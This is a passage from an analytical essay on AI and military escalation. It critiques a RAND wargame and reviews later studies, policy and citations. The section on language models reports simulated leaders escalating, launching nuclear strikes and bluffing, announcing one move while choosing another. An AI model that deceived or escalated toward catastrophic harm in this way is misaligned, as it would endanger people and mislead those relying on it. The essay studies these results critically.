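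De-escalation is hard to recognise because restraint often means doing less. A battery that stops firing may be obeying a ceasefire, or it may have run out of missiles or lost its radar. People also have trouble telling these apart, but they can connect the silence with a speech that morning or a call from an ambassador. A weapon whose software searches only for exposed targets cannot use that information. Its commander could order it to stop, but a weapon designed to keep fighting when communications fail might not receive the order.

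Agreed rules could help with some of this. Experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, considered encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft in the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense, the resulting report recommended that Washington lead in setting rules of the road to prevent collisions and possible escalation. A fixed rule about distance or right of way is much easier to program than a judgement about what an opponent intends, but it would be less useful for interpreting a gesture that a government invents during a crisis.

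### Language models as players

Laird's example is a thought experiment, but researchers have since put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of simulated states. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each ran a nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. They ran ten simulations per model in each of three scenarios.

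None of the models showed statistically significant de-escalation during the simulations, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7 per cent. Some of the nuclear attacks were attempts to end a conflict by escalating it. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

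The game in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) deals more closely with signalling. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. Their mildest move was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. Threats worked poorly, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves.

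The models often treated restraint as weakness, much as Laird feared. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted on it, and its opponents escalated and won every time. They had predicted GPT-5.2's behaviour correctly, and the same prediction became a mistake only in games with a deadline. In one of those, Claude had a large lead one turn before the end. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat and inferred that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then jumped to threatening a strategic nuclear strike, and won.

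Payne also included accidents. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen. Only the side that made the move knew this was unintended, so the opponent could not reliably tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Three moves became all-out nuclear war, two of them because accidents escalated lesser choices.

The rules of this game favoured escalation. The side that chose the more severe move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that held back therefore usually lost ground, however its opponent interpreted the move. The 95 per cent figure is thus a poor estimate of what the same models would do in a crisis where both sides could gain from stopping.

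A small trial suggests that an AI player's goal strongly affects whether it escalates. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players control of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

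League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of picking from a list, so the lack of a list, and not just the lack of a fixed goal, might explain why their results differ from Payne's. League and Dawson are responding to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the models' training text because it contains far more about coercion than about de-escalation. Even if goals matter, training could too, for example by making nuclear threats the first thing a model tries once it has orders to win. But a model that always treated restraint as an invitation to attack should not have found a way out of the first two crises.

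### From language models to weapons

None of the three studies directly tests RAND's claim about machines reading human signals, because in all of them machines played against machines. The players also had a very different job from the weapons in Laird's example. A language model in a wargame receives a written account of the crisis, often including the opponent's stated intentions, and chooses a policy for a whole country. A missile-defence system receives radar tracks and decides whether to fire. It gets no diplomatic messages, so it can't misinterpret them, but it may keep firing during a pause that any language model would recognise.

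Payne writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", but expects AI to play a growing part in choosing targets, assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis. The closest match to this role in RAND's game is Laoshi, the system that advised China on its moves. A language model advising a military staff could read an offer of a truce, but whether it recommended accepting might depend on what the staff had told it to achieve.

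## What one wargame can show, and how the study has been used

RAND's findings on speed, crews and autonomy settings all draw on a single wargame. How far anyone can rely on them depends on what kind of game it was.

An analytic game tests a hypothesis, so a bizarre move can ruin it. In an exploratory game like RAND's, the same move may be the most useful part of the game. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write that most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed lack adequate statistics, control runs or allowance for bias.

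### What a single game can establish

A single game can show that its players found a path to war conceivable. In RAND's game, the players moved from a declaration to a missile attack on the allied fleets, and they had reasons for each step. That is enough to undermine a claim that such an escalation could never happen. The designers had wondered whether robots might fight only robots, and one counterexample is a good reason for planners not to count on that.

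One game can't establish how likely the path to a missile attack is. Even if the scenario would end that way in only one play out of twenty, RAND could have happened to run that one. A reliable rate from many plays still might not match real crises, because games give players a strong bias toward action, as League and Dawson point out. Players who have given up a day to take part seldom choose to do nothing, while a government can do nothing for a week.

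It is also hard to tell what caused the escalation, because RAND's summary mentions no comparison game without autonomous systems. China might have sunk a crewed cargo ship and lost a submarine anyway. In the Pentagon's 2014 example, ordinary human misjudgement was enough to cause escalation between the same three countries, so the setting may explain much of what happened. To test the effect of speed in particular, designers would have to run a game with the same machines slowed down. Interviewing the players afterwards can partly replace the missing comparison, but a player can only guess what would have happened with slower machines.

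Who plays can also affect the outcome. A different Chinese team might have responded to the loss of the submarine with a protest, or fired on the first day. League and Dawson add that people's backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure, and that their physical and mental state changes from day to day. Running the game with many teams would average out some of these differences.

More runs would not help if people invented Laoshi's decisions. League and Dawson compare a biased language model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, which gives a precise but wrong weight however often the steak is weighed. Likewise, if the designers or players assumed that military AI is fast and baffling, a hundred games would show the consequences of that assumption in great detail without testing whether it was true. Such an assumption would probably be the RAND game's most serious weakness.

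Wong, drawing on Schelling, argues that games bring up things nobody had thought to list. This is a good answer to the complaint that the study proved little, because an experiment can test only the factors its designers thought to vary. Wong also told RAND that games can get experts "shouting at each other", which brings out differences in perception that a written study may never reveal.

RAND was fairly careful about what one wargame can show. It describes the report as exploratory and as an "initial examination", and most of its claims contain a "may" or a "could". The exception is the statement that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". The last three words properly limit the claim to one game, but they don't establish that speed caused the escalation in that game.

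### Later games with comparison groups

In 2023 CSIS ran two tabletop exercises as a randomised trial. Its researchers complained that nobody had tested the arguments about AI and instability, which rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. The 29 players all had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. Purple followed a script that escalated in every round, whatever the players did.

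CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned how capable the AI was. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how capable it was or how Purple used it in making decisions.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The groups did not differ significantly in the overall severity of their choices, although the informed group picked the mildest kind of signal ten times and the uninformed group four times. By the third round, Purple had attacked airfields, ports and satellites and was threatening to use nuclear weapons. The uninformed group now chose significantly harsher conventional responses than the informed group, and argued that a hard blow would prevent something worse. The groups still gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk.

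Both groups in the CSIS trial faced a rival with AI, so the trial compared players who knew about that AI with players who did not. It had no group whose rival lacked AI, which CSIS suggests adding in future studies. CSIS therefore overstates the first-round result when it says the result runs contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. With only 29 players, the trial could also have missed a moderate effect.

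Another reason for caution about the one significant difference is that CSIS reports at least six statistical comparisons between the groups. If they were independent and CSIS used the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in four. If the difference is real, it supports RAND's concern about machines that people do not understand, but not its finding on speed. It would also refine that concern, because ignorance led to harsher choices only after heavy fighting had begun. This fits RAND's game, in which the single-destroyer blockade baffled the Americans but they did not attack it.

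*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger game, which the Hoover Institution's wargaming group helped run. It had 214 national security experts in 48 teams, each advising the American president during a crisis set in 2026. A US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

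Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the weapon as accurate and whether they described its crew as well trained. In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon, whatever the team had advised, and that a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The researchers then told teams, at random, either that China wanted to escalate or that it wanted to keep the status quo.

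China's posture affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This is a little worrying, because experts should be more careful with a less accurate weapon. For RAND's claims, the results suggest that players may care more about what the opponent seems to want than about the machine's qualities. However, this game dealt with an accident, while RAND's finding on speed concerns inadvertent escalation. Every team also had the AI weapon and saw it misfire, so the game can't show whether teams would have chosen differently if a sailor's mistake had caused the same deaths.

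Lamparth and colleagues also had language models play the game while imitating teams of experts. GPT-4o, the newest of the three models, matched the human teams' rate of use for only 9 of the 21 possible actions. These models are now old, and they were imitating people, while a person playing Laoshi would be imitating a machine. Still, the mismatch is a reason to doubt that a human player can stand in for a military AI system just by trying to think like one.

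The CSIS and Hoover designs were also limited because a scripted opponent can't misread an action, so inadvertent escalation can't really occur. RAND's game had live opponents, so it was better suited to producing this kind of escalation, although worse at explaining it.

### Rules for uncrewed vessels

A 2024 game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution examined possible remedies. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a crisis set six years in the future, in which an American carrier group supports the Philippines against China in the South China Sea. Both powers have large forces of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, drew up safety measures ranging from an American statement of norms to extensive negotiations with Beijing. A group of experts played through the crisis.

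Existing rules fit these craft badly. Some require precautions such as a constant lookout, which an uncrewed vessel can't provide, and others cover only crewed vessels and aircraft. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them.

Shugart gives three reasons. The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vessels to behave this way anyway. A public declaration would also put some pressure on Beijing. Even if Chinese craft behaved dangerously, there would be fewer accidents because American craft would not add to the confusion.

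The argument is good for accidents. If American vessels would have followed the rules anyway, most of the benefit must come from publishing them, so that Chinese crews and programmers know what to expect. The same knowledge could help a Chinese commander who wanted to harass the American craft. A rule about safe distances does little to stop someone who means to get too close, like the Russian pilots who forced an American drone to crash into the Black Sea in 2023. It also would have done little in RAND's game, where China sank the cargo ship during a campaign to stop Japanese shipping.

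### Who has cited the study

Junichi Fukuda, who wrote the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, used the study to consider what Japan and the United States should expect in a conflict with China. He warns that wargames depend on their participants and that nobody can be certain events would unfold this way, but he later presents the allies' passive position as the game's "unavoidable conclusion". Different players could quite easily have avoided that conclusion, for example by having the allies escort cargo ships before China sank one.

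Sacks, writing in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* in 2023, cites the RAND report in three notes. The first, which cites nothing else, supports a passage that begins "Recent wargames have demonstrated" and describes autonomous systems as worse than people at understanding signals and more likely to escalate. But the report describes a single exploratory game, and Sacks turns its phrase "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame" into a claim about autonomous systems in general. In its summary, RAND says only that machines will "likely" be worse at understanding signals, and lists this among the implications for deterrence, separately from the insights from the game. Because people may have played the machines, the game could not have demonstrated that machines are worse at understanding signals.

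Sacks also cites the report for the idea that switching a weapon to autonomous operation can show determination, and develops a framework around it. In one example, a state enforces a naval blockade with autonomous weapons that will attack any foreign vessel that comes too close. Sacks argues that deterrence is most stable when the weapons behave predictably and the approaching side knows it, and therefore recommends testing them openly. The logic is reasonable, but the RAND game gives it little support, since China only watched when the allies set their missile defences to full autonomy. Sacks last cites the report when suggesting that researchers study mixed crewed and uncrewed forces, which is a fair way to use an exploratory study.

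Official influence is harder to find. The US National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, published its final report in 2021. The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* warns of "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". The commission expected AI to speed up war and leave less time for de-escalation, and it mentioned the risk of people or machines misreading signals. These concerns closely resemble RAND's conclusions, but they were common by then, and none of the chapter's 32 endnotes names the RAND study. The chapter is therefore not evidence that the study shaped the commission's views.

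The commission judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that autonomous weapons were safe and reliable, and it opposed a global ban. Wong and colleagues, however, had found that planning was not keeping pace with the problem of escalation. Both could be right, because a reliable weapon can still provoke an opponent.

### What became of the four recommendations

Researchers have done a fair amount of work on deterrence theory, the subject of RAND's first recommendation. *Disrupting Deterrence*, a later RAND report by Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, examines how new technologies affect strategic deterrence. Lonergan's work on the credibility of automated threats and the British survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz address questions that the 2020 study raised. RAND's recommendation may not have prompted this work, since many people were already interested in the subject.

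RAND also wanted new systems evaluated for their potential to escalate a conflict. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, deals mostly with accidents. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original 2012 version aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", including failures caused by coding errors, malfunctions and enemy cyberattacks. NSCAI adds that the directive required designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials had to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and had not updated it again as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

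The requirements that NSCAI and the Federation of American Scientists describe do not oblige anyone to review a weapon's escalation risk, though a senior official could ask about it before approving the weapon. The swarms in Laird's Kaliningrad example could have passed every test and still caused escalation.

Decision-support software is another gap in the policy. The 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself. An adviser like Laoshi would probably fall outside that definition, even though it sent a destroyer to blockade a port. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring more software under the policy, though possibly not software that plans blockades.

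The policy has been changing in 2026, mainly to speed up deployment. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect service members and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A yearly review would be a convenient time to add an escalation assessment, but the push for faster deployment makes that less likely.

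New operating concepts (plans for how forces will fight with the new systems) have received less attention of this kind. CSIS's 2023 study still recommended that the Pentagon examine how to attack an opponent's battle networks while paying attention to escalation. The concepts will probably develop faster now. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December, its planners had near-term deadlines to firm it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's plans for using drones in large numbers will involve choices about escalation, even if no one reviews them for that.

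Some diplomatic work is relevant to the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. It also suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, through which states could share information about their systems. NSCAI made a very similar proposal in 2021, and the idea has made little progress since.

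The call for more wargames at the operational and strategic levels has had the clearest response. The CSIS, Hoover and CNAS–Hoover games all dealt with decisions above the level of a single battle, and Garlauskas reported on another game, about underwater drones in a war over Taiwan. RAND's experiments with robotic combat vehicles, which Tarraf and colleagues published in December 2020, don't really count because they simulated fights between companies of soldiers. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one scenario four times with players acting as senior American officials, but they studied how the government should respond to advanced AI rather than how rival states deter each other.

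Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the Pentagon's wargaming is still unprepared for AI. More games would help, but what they compare matters at least as much as how many there are. Every team in the CSIS and Hoover trials faced a crisis involving military AI, so none showed how players would act without it. Running RAND's East Asian scenario with several groups of players, some with autonomous forces and some without, would test the 2020 finding much more directly.
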